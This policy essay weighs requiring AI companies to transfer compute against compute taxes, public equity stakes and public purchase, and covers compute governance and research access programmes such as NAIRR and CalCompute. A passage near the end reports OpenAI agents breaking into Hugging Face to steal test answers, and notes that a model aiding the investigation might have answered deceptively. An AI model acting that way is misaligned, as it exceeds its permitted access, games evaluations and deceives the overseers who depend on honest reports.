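Machine time is hard to place in this ranking because, as Trammell and Ho acknowledge, control has more than one dimension. A shareholder can vote on what the whole company does but can't run a program on its machines. With machine time, a university can run its own experiments without the company's approval, but it has no say in how the company uses the other 95% of the accelerators.

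At the far end of their ranking, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some valuable equipment and a device that can direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. They use this "kill switch" mainly to illustrate the principle. If machines do nearly all the work, people can no longer gain political influence by going on strike, but they could switch off the machines they own. Ordinary machine time gives recipients much less power, because the company still runs the data centre and could cut them off.

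### Taxing compute

A compute tax is a charge on chips, data centres or the calculations they perform. Supporters want it to raise money, slow the replacement of workers, or both. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish between taxing the machines and taxing the AI services that consumers buy. A tax on households' chatbot subscriptions is much like a sales tax, whereas a tax on accelerators falls on capital that businesses use to produce other things. Korinek and Lockwood advise against relying on taxing such capital while humans still account for most consumption.

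This reasoning follows a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Suppose a delivery company can plan its routes with $100 of compute, or with $105 of staff time and older software. It chooses compute until a 10% compute tax raises the cost of that option to $110, then switches to the $105 method. The economy now uses $5 more in resources to produce the same routes, and the treasury collects nothing from the company. A tax on the final delivery charge would raise money without giving the company a reason to choose the more expensive method.

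Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, adds that the cost would spread to drug discovery, weather forecasting and everything else that uses AI. He also expects companies to move training to Canada or the Gulf states, and doubts that lawmakers can define taxable compute without leaving loopholes or taxing every device with a processor.

An obligation to transfer compute affects investment much as a tax does. A company that needs 95,000 accelerators and must give away the use of 5% of its total has to buy 100,000, which raises the cost of each one it can use by about 5.3%. But recipients get machine time rather than money, so the harm to investment is worth accepting only if they use that time for something more valuable than what the government could have bought with the same money.

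A compute tax could also raise only a limited amount. Under the range that the CFTC cites, a 10% tax on services from all the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have raised $43–130 billion a year. That is roughly $130–380 per American, and the US couldn't tax the whole world's compute. The tax base is growing quickly, but for now a tax at this rate couldn't pay for a basic income that people could live on.

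The best argument for the tax is that slowing automation is worth some lost efficiency. Representative Greg Casar made this case in a New York Times interview, republished as MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026). In August 2026 he introduced a bill to tax AI companies and fund public jobs. The tax would start low and rise if AI caused large job losses, so the money would arrive when workers needed it. It would apply to a company's tokens or its AI revenue, whichever was higher, because a company could otherwise reduce its tax by redefining a token.

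Economic theory gives Casar some support. Korinek and Lockwood describe work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showing that a tax on technology that replaces workers can be worthwhile if it is costly to compensate people afterwards. The tax encourages companies to develop tools that make workers more productive instead, but it stops working once human labour has lost most of its value. Korinek and Lockwood think compute taxes could become an important source of revenue further in the future, in an economy where AI systems use much of what they produce.

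*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable. A tax on use or revenue would reach them, and so would an obligation to transfer compute. The transfer obligation could require machine time from a company with little cash to spare.

### Taking shares

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax that large AI companies would pay in shares. Like a compute-transfer obligation, it would be compulsory and collect something other than money. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require any company with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales to give a public fund 50% of its equity. A company with 100 million shares, for example, could issue another 100 million to the fund, halving every existing owner's percentage. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them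 from their AI business within 90 days.

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% of its value a year, or just over $1,000 per American. That is more than eight times the rental value of each person's share if OpenAI had given away all its compute. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund couldn't sell its shares and would depend on company dividends, although many AI companies aren't profitable. Large technology companies rarely pay dividends close to 5% of their market value, so the payments would probably start much lower unless Congress found the money elsewhere.

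*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, is only partly right that AI companies, not the government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The public would pay nothing for its shares, so it couldn't lose an initial investment. But the fund's value would fall along with other shareholders' holdings, and anyone who had come to rely on its payments would suffer.

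The strongest case for taking shares is *Sharing the Algorithm*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors whose idea Sanders adopted. The paper argues that public owners would get information directly from the company and could influence decisions before harm occurred, whereas regulators often react afterwards. Large companies issue shares routinely, so paying in shares would be simple, and the public would benefit from future growth even if the companies made no profit today. The paper also argues that the public deserves a share because companies trained their models on people's writing, images and conversations, often without permission.

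A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares to protect workers, public safety and competition. If it held exactly half the votes, it could block a proposal that needed a majority, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one. It could also press the company to give researchers computing time, so a large shareholding might achieve some of what a requirement to transfer compute would.

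Senator Angus King told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that a government with a stake in a company would have a conflict of interest when considering a rule that might reduce the company's profits. Senator Tim Kaine was open to discussing the idea but feared that competitors would expect to lose government contracts to partly state-owned companies. Sanders's bill would reduce this problem by covering every large AI company, but the conflict of interest would remain. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, which is sympathetic to the bill, objects from the left that taxpayers would profit from companies that displace workers and burn fossil fuels.

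A 50% tax could also discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood find that an unexpected, one-time tax on existing capital does less economic damage than a yearly one, because investors can't undo what they have already built. But they consider it impractical, partly because investors would fear that the government might repeat it. Under Sanders's bill, investors would know that the tax would be repeated, because it applies to each new company that reaches $200 million in AI sales. A start-up with $190 million might sell itself, split up or stop growing to avoid giving away half its shares. A 5% compute duty would have a much smaller effect at any such threshold, though the company would owe it every year.

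According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, the Financial Times reported that Altman was floating a much smaller stake, with leading AI companies giving 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. If this covered the same companies as Sanders's bill, the stake would be worth about $700 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each American roughly $100. Existing owners would keep nearly all their shares, so investors would have much less to fear. The government would also have less money at stake when it regulated the companies, although $700 billion is still enough to create a conflict of interest.

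Bearer-Friend and Polcz object that a voluntary deal could give the public non-voting shares, and that this or a later administration could cancel the deal. They suspect that companies would expect weaker regulation in return. Even with full voting rights, a 5% shareholder can rarely block anything alone. A stake of this size is therefore mainly a way to share profits, and would do little for supporters who want the public to control AI.

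Five per cent of OpenAI's shares and 5% of its compute could provide similar value each year. At the trillion-dollar valuation that Bearer-Friend and Polcz give for its planned stock market listing, 5% of the shares would be worth $50 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would provide $2.5 billion. Five per cent of OpenAI's end-2025 compute would rent for about $2.1 billion a year at October 2026 prices. The public would receive the $2.5 billion only if OpenAI paid large dividends or the fund holding the shares could sell some, while researchers could start using the accelerators immediately.

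## Where transfers fit in research on compute governance

Sanders and Altman mostly want to share the profits from AI. People who study compute governance worry more about who can build powerful AI systems and who can stop a dangerous one. A transfer of 5,000 accelerators saves the recipient money, but these researchers also care that it may give another organisation the means to train a large model.

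### Why compute is easier to govern than software

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that data and algorithms lack:

- It is detectable. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide.
- It is excludable. The owner of a chip can keep other people from using it.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and measure their performance.
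- Its supply chain is concentrated. Only a few companies design advanced chips, manufacture them or build the equipment that manufacturers need.

Governments can use these properties for visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who has compute and roughly what they do with it, perhaps through an international register of chips. Allocation means influencing who gets compute. Enforcement means preventing forbidden uses, for example by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. The 19 authors disagree widely about which of these policies they would want.

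A transfer obligation is a form of allocation, but it also needs visibility and enforcement. A regulator needs to know how many chips a company has to calculate 5% of them, and it has little influence after the transfer unless it can cut off the recipient. Sastry and colleagues are a little optimistic about measurement, because counting chips is much easier than working out a fair share of a fleet that contains different kinds of chips.

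### Four uses of allocation

Sastry and colleagues describe four things that governments could do by changing who gets compute. Public purchase could support most of them.

| Aim | Example | Is public purchase enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance beneficial AI faster than harmful AI | Free compute for cyberdefence, climate or health projects | Yes, unless owners refuse to rent out suitable machines |
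| Spread AI development across and within countries | Cheap access to existing capacity for poorer countries | Yes for helping recipients, but not for shrinking the largest companies' share directly |
| Change the overall pace of AI | A public reserve that buys new chips and releases them gradually | Probably not, because chipmakers may prefer other buyers |
| Build a joint international project | A "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory | Yes, if enough countries contribute |

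Requiring a large company to transfer a small share of its computing capacity narrows the gap with the recipient only slightly more than buying the recipient the same capacity. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators and a university has 1,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. If the government buys the university another 5,000, the company keeps its whole fleet and has 16.7 times as many as the university. If the company has to provide the 5,000 from its own fleet, it has 15.8 times as many. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the university's gain rather than the company's loss.

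Slowing AI down would require more compulsion. Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve," in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the newest chips at market value, then sell or lease them at a pace they considered safe. For example, they might fill half of each order and hold back the rest for at least six months. If a chipmaker did not want to sell its whole output to the government, the United States could possibly use the Defense Production Act, which lets the Defense Department place orders that suppliers must serve first. This would be a compulsory sale, but by chipmakers rather than AI companies. The reserve would probably also raise the price of compute, and its chips would lose value as better ones arrived.

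A joint project could rely entirely on public money. If twenty countries split the cost of a site like Abilene equally, each would pay $1.6 billion.

### More scrutiny and more developers

Spreading compute can make AI safer or more dangerous. A few companies control most of the evidence about the most powerful models, and outsiders with their own compute can test some of those companies' claims. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) value outside access to AI partly because it spreads both power and information about what models can do. But every new developer needs good security and safety staff, and a single careless developer could release a dangerous model. Sastry and colleagues note that protecting one large project may be cheaper than protecting many, and that countries may find it harder to agree on limits if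 more of them have a lot of compute.

Much depends on how many accelerators each recipient gets. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 5,000 accelerators would take 19 months to perform 10^26 operations. The same number of chips running 2.5 times as fast would take less than eight months, while 100 of the slower chips would take 79 years.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. One recipient with 5,000 fast chips could therefore carry out a training run of that size within a year, while fifty recipients with 100 chips each could not. The larger recipient would still need good data and Anthropic's methods, which took many experiments to develop.

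The form of the transfer also affects whether the company's safeguards apply. They still apply if a hospital uses the company's finished model to look for flaws in the hospital's software. A recipient given machine time can run anything, including a downloadable model with its safeguards removed. Sastry and colleagues suggest subsidised inference for defensive work such as cybersecurity, which would spread some of the benefits without giving anyone a training cluster.

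A government testing institute could use 5,000 accelerators to examine other developers' models, while a start-up might use them to release a rival model. Sastry and colleagues expect the overwhelming majority of academic and non-profit recipients to use subsidised compute well. They still want oversight because poorly supervised funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields.

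### If the company builds more

A company with 100,000 accelerators could respond to a 5% transfer requirement by buying another 5,263. Its own work would continue as before while outsiders used the extra machines, so the law would speed up AI development overall. In a shortage, the extra chips would have to come from other buyers, who might include the start-ups and universities that legislators wanted to help.

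If the company doesn't replace the machines, its research slows only slightly. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

A 5% cut in research compute reduces this rate by 2.3%. If research uses half of the company's compute and absorbs the whole transfer, research compute falls by 10% and the rate by 4.6%.

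People who want to slow AI down have proposed much larger changes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute spent on making AI more capable from 64% to 19%, and uses the rest mainly for customers and safety work. Under Tadepalli's formula, that would slow software progress by about 42% if research labour stayed the same. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly improving AI) by a year.

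The proposal changes what a company does with its compute but doesn't require it to give any away. A government could combine the two policies by sending some of the freed capacity to outsiders. It would have to apply the cap to recipients too, because otherwise another developer could use the transferred capacity to continue the same research.

### Checking who receives the compute

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks help governments detect money laundering. Providers would secure their machines, keep records, verify facts about customers and cut off those who break the rules.

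A provider of transferred compute could first check who the recipient is, who controls it and whether sanctions apply. It could then record how many accelerators the recipient used and for how long, and compare the total with the approved amount. If the recipient broke the rules, the provider could suspend its access.

An identity check would probably be enough for small allocations. A student with ten accelerators for a month could perform about 10^22 operations, one ten-thousandth of 10^26. The provider should still look for groups that combine many small accounts into one large project.

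The obligated company has a conflict of interest if it makes these checks itself. It might want to know what a competitor or critic is working on, or look for an excuse to cut off their access. A public body should therefore decide who is eligible and hear appeals, and the company should see only what it needs to run and secure the machines.

### Checking what recipients do with it

Heim and colleagues think that providers can probably distinguish a large training run from inference, and estimate how much compute the run used, without seeing the customer's code or data. One difference providers can observe is that a cluster answering users' questions constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster typically reads from local storage.

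Providers currently need access to a recipient's code and data to verify which data a model was trained on or whether the recipient ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even from the machine's operator, might eventually let recipients prove such facts without revealing everything else, though Heim and colleagues say this needs further research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both classifying and verifying computing workloads as unsolved problems.

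Better monitoring still wouldn't settle what counts as safety research. Suppose a group receives computing time to study deception by AI. It trains deceptive models, finds a cheaper way to train them and publishes the method. The group has done what it promised, but every developer can now train models more cheaply.

Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield would also rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, though they would exempt projects that use very little compute. This strict approach makes sense for a limit on large companies. But if it were a condition of a transfer, a small research group could lose its machines because its work happened to make AI more capable.

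AI companies have begun to classify their own compute. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic found safety work accounted for 6% of its AI research compute during one week in July 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. A transfer programme could require its largest recipients to provide similar access. For small recipients, a limit on the amount of compute is easier to enforce than a promise about how they will use it.

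### Sharing compute between countries

*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, uses the terms "Compute North" for countries that host advanced chips and "Compute South" for those that have to rent them. A government in the Compute South can attach conditions to new data centres on its territory, as Brazil does, but it can't compel a company to share machines in Texas. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, whose government might be able to compel companies to share it.

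Sastry and colleagues argue that shipping chips to poorer countries is usually a poor way to help them for now, because many lack the electricity, water and specialists that large data centres require. They say it would be faster to reserve part of the world's existing capacity for these countries at subsidised prices. This is the closest the paper comes to a compute-transfer obligation, though they do not specify whether companies or governments would pay. One percent of the American share of the world's AI compute would be worth roughly $3–9 billion a year, based on the CFTC's range for the value of the world total.

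Supporters of international benefit sharing argue that people everywhere bear some of the risks of AI and helped create the data that companies use to train it. Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that could offer countries access to safe, advanced AI if they accepted stricter regulation or limits on military uses.

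Remote machine time would suit such a bargain better than chips, because the provider could withdraw it from a country that broke the agreement. But it would also leave the country dependent on the provider, and such dependence is a large part of what the Compute South wants to escape. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing facilities, funded partly by development banks and donors, with an explicit duty to serve developing countries. It also recommends independent review of who qualifies and software that users can move to another provider. None of these measures would require companies to transfer computing capacity.

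Safety conditions that require strong regulators could also exclude many of the poorest countries, which most need help. Sastry and colleagues therefore want to help these countries build up their governments' capacity as well.

### Priority for American buyers

The US Senate has voted for a rule that would have kept more chips at home. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before they exported advanced chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. To get an export licence, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* explains, Nvidia or AMD would have had to confirm that:

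- American customers didn't want the chips;
- no American orders were waiting;
- the export wouldn't delay deliveries to American customers;
- the export wouldn't harm American companies operating abroad.

Unlike a compute-transfer obligation, the bill applied to companies that sell chips, set no percentage and gave buyers only priority in buying, so a university without money would have gained nothing. During a shortage, the rule could still have worked as an export ban, because Nvidia could never have met the second condition if American companies always had orders waiting.

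Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* objects that foreign buyers would probably be willing to pay less if they knew an American company could take the chips at the last minute. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* points out that the bill would also have covered older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules.

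In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 to pass the annual defence bill with the GAIN AI Act attached (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). The House version had no such provision, and Congress left the Act out of the final text that December.

### Algorithmic progress

All these policies assume that compute remains important, but better algorithms keep reducing the amount developers need. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability, so they could compare models even if no test covered both. They estimate that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year, so a developer could reach the same ability a year later with about one-sixth of the compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses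 an earlier estimate of about threefold a year.

Efficiency gains this large could turn a harmless allocation into a risky one. The table shows how long 100 accelerators would take to train a model as capable as one that originally required 10^26 operations, if the recipient had the latest algorithms.

| Years after the original model | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 years | 79 years |
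| 1 | 26 years | 13 years |
| 2 | 9 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 2.9 years | 4.4 months |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that regulators will have to either monitor more compute over time or start by monitoring a large amount. A transfer programme that exempts small recipients from checks would likewise have to lower its exemption limits.

The table probably overstates what small recipients can do. Many new methods help large training runs more than small ones, according to *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method makes a small run only 1.1 times as efficient but a very large one four times as efficient. Leading developers will also have built better models after three years, so the recipient would match an old model, which is a danger only if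 that model could already cause serious harm.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. California's SB 1047 had a threshold of 10^26 operations, so it wouldn't have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026. Developers can also improve a model after its initial training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

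*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that a statement about "most" models allows for the strongest ones to have used more than 10^26 operations, and that the effect on such agreements depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require.

Compute is still valuable, partly because researchers use it to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the research compute that Anthropic would have had good reason to add. If Tadepalli is right, governments that want to influence the pace of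 AI should pay more attention to a company's total research compute than to its largest training run.

Algorithmic progress also helps the company recover from a small transfer. At the two rates in the table, better algorithms would make up for a 5% loss of training compute in 10 to 17 days. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that American developers could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last.

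By the same calculation, a recipient with one-twentieth of a company's training compute and access to the same algorithms would be only about 1.7 to 2.7 years behind that company. A 5% transfer to a single capable developer could therefore create a serious competitor while barely slowing the company that provided the machines.

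## Compute for academic and safety researchers

A university that receives 5,000 accelerators is much less likely than a start-up to release a rival model. It will probably publish what it learns, so others can use the research for free. Supporters of giving compute to researchers base their case on this public benefit. They also argue that a lack of compute prevents some of this research, that AI companies have the capacity researchers need, and that legally requiring companies to provide it would work better than having the government buy it.

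Giving researchers compute has the clearest public value when they study the companies' own models, because a company has little reason to publish evidence that its product is dangerous. Many academic projects lack this justification, and some would use an accelerator less productively than the company that owns it. The companies certainly have the capacity, but it is harder to establish whether researchers are short of it.

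### The gap between universities and companies

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) examined 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences. It found that large technology companies and universities ranked in the world's top 50 had increased their presence at the main AI conferences since 2012, when deep learning, the training of large neural networks, became unexpectedly successful. Other universities had fallen behind them. Ahmed and Wahed analysed the text of the papers and concluded that access to compute explained this divergence, which they called the "compute divide". But top universities also have more money for staff and closer ties to companies, so the effect of compute is difficult to isolate.

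*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined papers and also grouped notable models by the compute used to train them, then compared the institutions that built them. Purely academic teams had become rarer in research that needs a lot of compute, especially on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Besiroglu and colleagues say only that this coincided with the compute divide. They also mention that academic groups may lack engineers who specialise in the hardware, which free computing time wouldn't fix. They worry most that fewer outsiders will scrutinise influential models.

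Both studies are now history, but they explain why governments began to treat academic compute as a policy problem.

### What researchers said they needed

By contrast, *"The Main Resource is the Human"* (Musser, Gelles and colleagues, 2023) concluded that talent was probably a bigger constraint than compute for most researchers. The report is based on a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, which asked more than 400 AI researchers how they used compute and how far a lack of it held them back. CSET ran the survey in June and July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

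*Resource Democratization* (2024), by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, analysed the same survey and counted more than 500 participants. The participants worried more about talent and data than about compute, except for those who already used a lot of compute and wanted more. Academics differed little from people in industry.

These results are compatible with a compute divide. Suppose 100 academics work in a field, 90 on small models and 10 on large ones. If all 10 need more machines and none of the 90 do, 90% of academics will report in a survey that they have enough, even though universities have almost disappeared from research on large models. Some of the 90 may also have chosen small models because they knew they could never afford large ones, and asking about their current project wouldn't reveal that.

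A transfer programme should give a lot of compute to a few groups that can use it, instead of dividing it equally among all academics. Suppose 5,000 accelerators were divided equally among 100 academics, only 10 of whom wanted to train large models. Each academic would get 50 accelerators. Those 10 would still be unable to train a large model, and the other 90 would have little use for their share.

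Newer survey evidence is limited. In an undated survey by Prolific, 15% of AI practitioners named compute and other resources as their biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work. Human feedback came first with 30%, followed by evaluation with 24% and gaps in theory with 22%. Prolific recruits people to provide human feedback, so it has a commercial interest in human feedback ranking first. Its respondents also weren't a sample of academics.

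### Why researchers now need to run agents

The 2022 survey treated talent and compute as separate needs. The two now partly overlap because a researcher can use compute to run AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) that do some of the work of a research assistant.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that serves models to users.

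Among OpenAI researchers who used coding agents in mid-August, the median researcher's daily model use was worth a little over $600 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By October, OpenAI put the median researcher's daily use at $2,400 and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30%. When it asked separately about their team's staff, the median answer was 40%.

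Each researcher would use $600,000 of model time a year at list prices, assuming $2,400 a day and 250 working days. An academic group of ten would need $6 million a year to work the same way, plus the cost of accelerators for its experiments.

OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced models. If they all used as much as the median OpenAI researcher, their usage would cost $240 million a day at list prices. The company can't plausibly be offering anything close to that, so recipients will still have much less help from AI agents than OpenAI's staff do.

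A transfer law written only for training could fail to meet researchers' need to run AI agents. Time on the company's machines would cover both uses, because a university can run agents there with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Use of the company's own models would give the university the company's best agents but no training capacity. A law could let recipients divide their entitlement between machine time and model use, as long as it didn't value model use at the company's list price.

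Agents don't remove the shortage of people, either. OpenAI's researchers still set the direction and check the results, and Help Net Security reports that they rarely assigned high-level planning to agents. A university with many agents and one experienced researcher would soon have more results than that researcher could check.

### The National AI Research Resource

The United States already gives researchers compute through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers submit proposals, and the programme matches approved projects with federal machines or with resources that companies donate, such as cloud credits. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the partners (GovExec, 2026), though no law requires them to take part.

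California Compute, a coalition that campaigns for public computing, puts the pilot's capacity at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s and calls it insufficient for national research needs. This capacity matches the transfer in the earlier example of a company with 100,000 accelerators, and is 0.3% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states with AI resources in its first two and a half years. Even if all 5,000 H100s had been available and busy throughout, each team would have received an average of about 14 accelerators for a year. That is enough for many experiments, but at the speed assumed earlier it amounts to about 1.8 × 10^23 operations, less than a five-hundredth of a 10^26-operation training run.

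NSF reports that the pilot has supported over 800 research projects and that some of the work would have been difficult or impossible without it. The project count doesn't measure how much of the research would have happened anyway. A better test would compare what approved applicants published over the next few years with what similar, narrowly rejected applicants published.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making the programme permanent. In September the agency announced an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, with $35 million over five years. The centre will run a single portal for applications, coordinate the organisations that provide machines, and train users. Its whole budget of $7 million a year would rent fewer than 300 H100s at October 2026 prices, so most of the programme's compute still has to come from federal facilities and donors.

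The CREATE AI Act would write the programme into law. The House Science Committee approved an earlier version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but Congress never enacted it. In June 2026 the committee approved a new version by 29 votes to 0. A Senate version, introduced in April, would give NSF one year to establish the resource.

The bill's supporters include the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies. Its support is easy to understand, since the bill would give researchers more compute without requiring any company to provide it. Even a permanent NAIRR could therefore lose donors. If Microsoft withdrew its credits, the programme would continue but have less compute to give out.

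### CalCompute

California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, called for a consortium to design a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and report by 1 January 2027. The cluster has no machines so far. While the bill was going through the legislature, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described CalCompute as a cloud platform that the public would fully own, housed within the University of California if possible, with staff to run it and train its users. The university could accept private donations for the cluster, but it could begin operating only if the legislature provided money.

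StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that the state left CalCompute out of its budget in May. With the approval of the agency that was supposed to assemble the consortium, an independent group that had been working with the agency assembled it instead. The consortium includes researchers from seven Californian universities, and its report will cover what computing resources the state already has and who lacks them.

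The group, also called CalCompute, asked online for donations to write the report, seeking $3,700 for AI models and $10,000 for compute. At October prices, $10,000 would rent one H100 for five months. The report still has to address how CalCompute will choose users, so nobody can yet judge its allocation method or results.

In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended funding the CalCompute cluster with a surcharge on the fees AI developers pay independent organisations for safety verification. Researchers could use the cluster to test advanced models and look for security risks. But the state's new audit laws don't require developers to get an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A company could avoid the surcharge by not paying for verification, so the charge could discourage safety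 checks that the state should encourage. It might also raise little money. For example, a 10% surcharge on $20 million of fees would raise $2 million, enough to rent about 83 H100s for a year.

### Buying the compute instead

Renting 5,000 H100s for a year would cost about $120 million at October prices. The federal government could afford to double NAIRR's capacity, and a purchase of that size would barely affect the price of compute. The government could also choose chips that suit the researchers, without negotiating over which of a company's chips to take.

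Some universities are already buying AI. CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that California State University has contracts with OpenAI worth roughly $56 million through 2029. The state's community colleges want $21 million next year for their own AI network, which would use open-weight models and which they expect to cost a fraction of the commercial price. Most of this money is for chatbots and other campus services, but the $56 million could instead rent about 20 million H100-hours, nearly half of what NAIRR's 5,000 H100s could provide in a year.

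Publicly funding compute for researchers is politically difficult. California created CalCompute by law but didn't fund it, whereas a requirement on companies wouldn't need annual funding from the budget. If OpenAI alone had to provide 5% of the compute it had at the end of 2025, researchers would get about 17 times the capacity of the NAIRR pilot.

This is a real advantage, but legislators should be uneasy about it. A $120 million programme has to compete with hospitals and schools for public money, so somebody has to explain why it should be funded instead of them. A transfer duty imposes the same kind of cost without anyone having to make that case. It could also replace some existing donations, because a company that now gives credits to NAIRR would probably count them towards its quota.

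For ordinary academic research, buying computing capacity with public money is the better policy if the legislature will fund it. The case for imposing a duty on companies is stronger where researchers need something that companies don't sell, or where buying it from the company under study would compromise the research.

### Researchers who depend on donations

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to a test. They carried out roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible.

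METR's researchers then had to examine about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, far too much for a few people to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. The work took six days instead of the planned two. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that it used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI provided free. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that its answers were deliberately false.

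METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use "significant free tokens" from companies for its evaluations, research and engineering, and its policy is to disclose conflicts of interest it can't remove. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI influenced its findings. But an organisation that may need another $400,000 of credits for the next incident has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody there threatens to withhold them.

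University researchers can face similar pressure. Suppose a donor gives a laboratory $500,000 of credits, renewed every January. In November, a doctoral student finds that the donor's model gives dangerous medical advice. The laboratory will probably publish the finding, but it may soften the summary, delay publication until February or choose another topic next time. The change of topic is the hardest to detect because outsiders can't see which studies the laboratory decided against.

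If researchers were legally entitled to compute, a company would have to provide it whatever they published, including criticism of the company. An intermediary alone can't guarantee this. In NAIRR, NSF stands between the donors and the researchers, but a donor can still leave. Under a transfer duty, the public body in charge could guarantee an allocation for several years and protect the right to publish. It could also pool machines from several companies, so that a group studying OpenAI used Google's or Amazon's.

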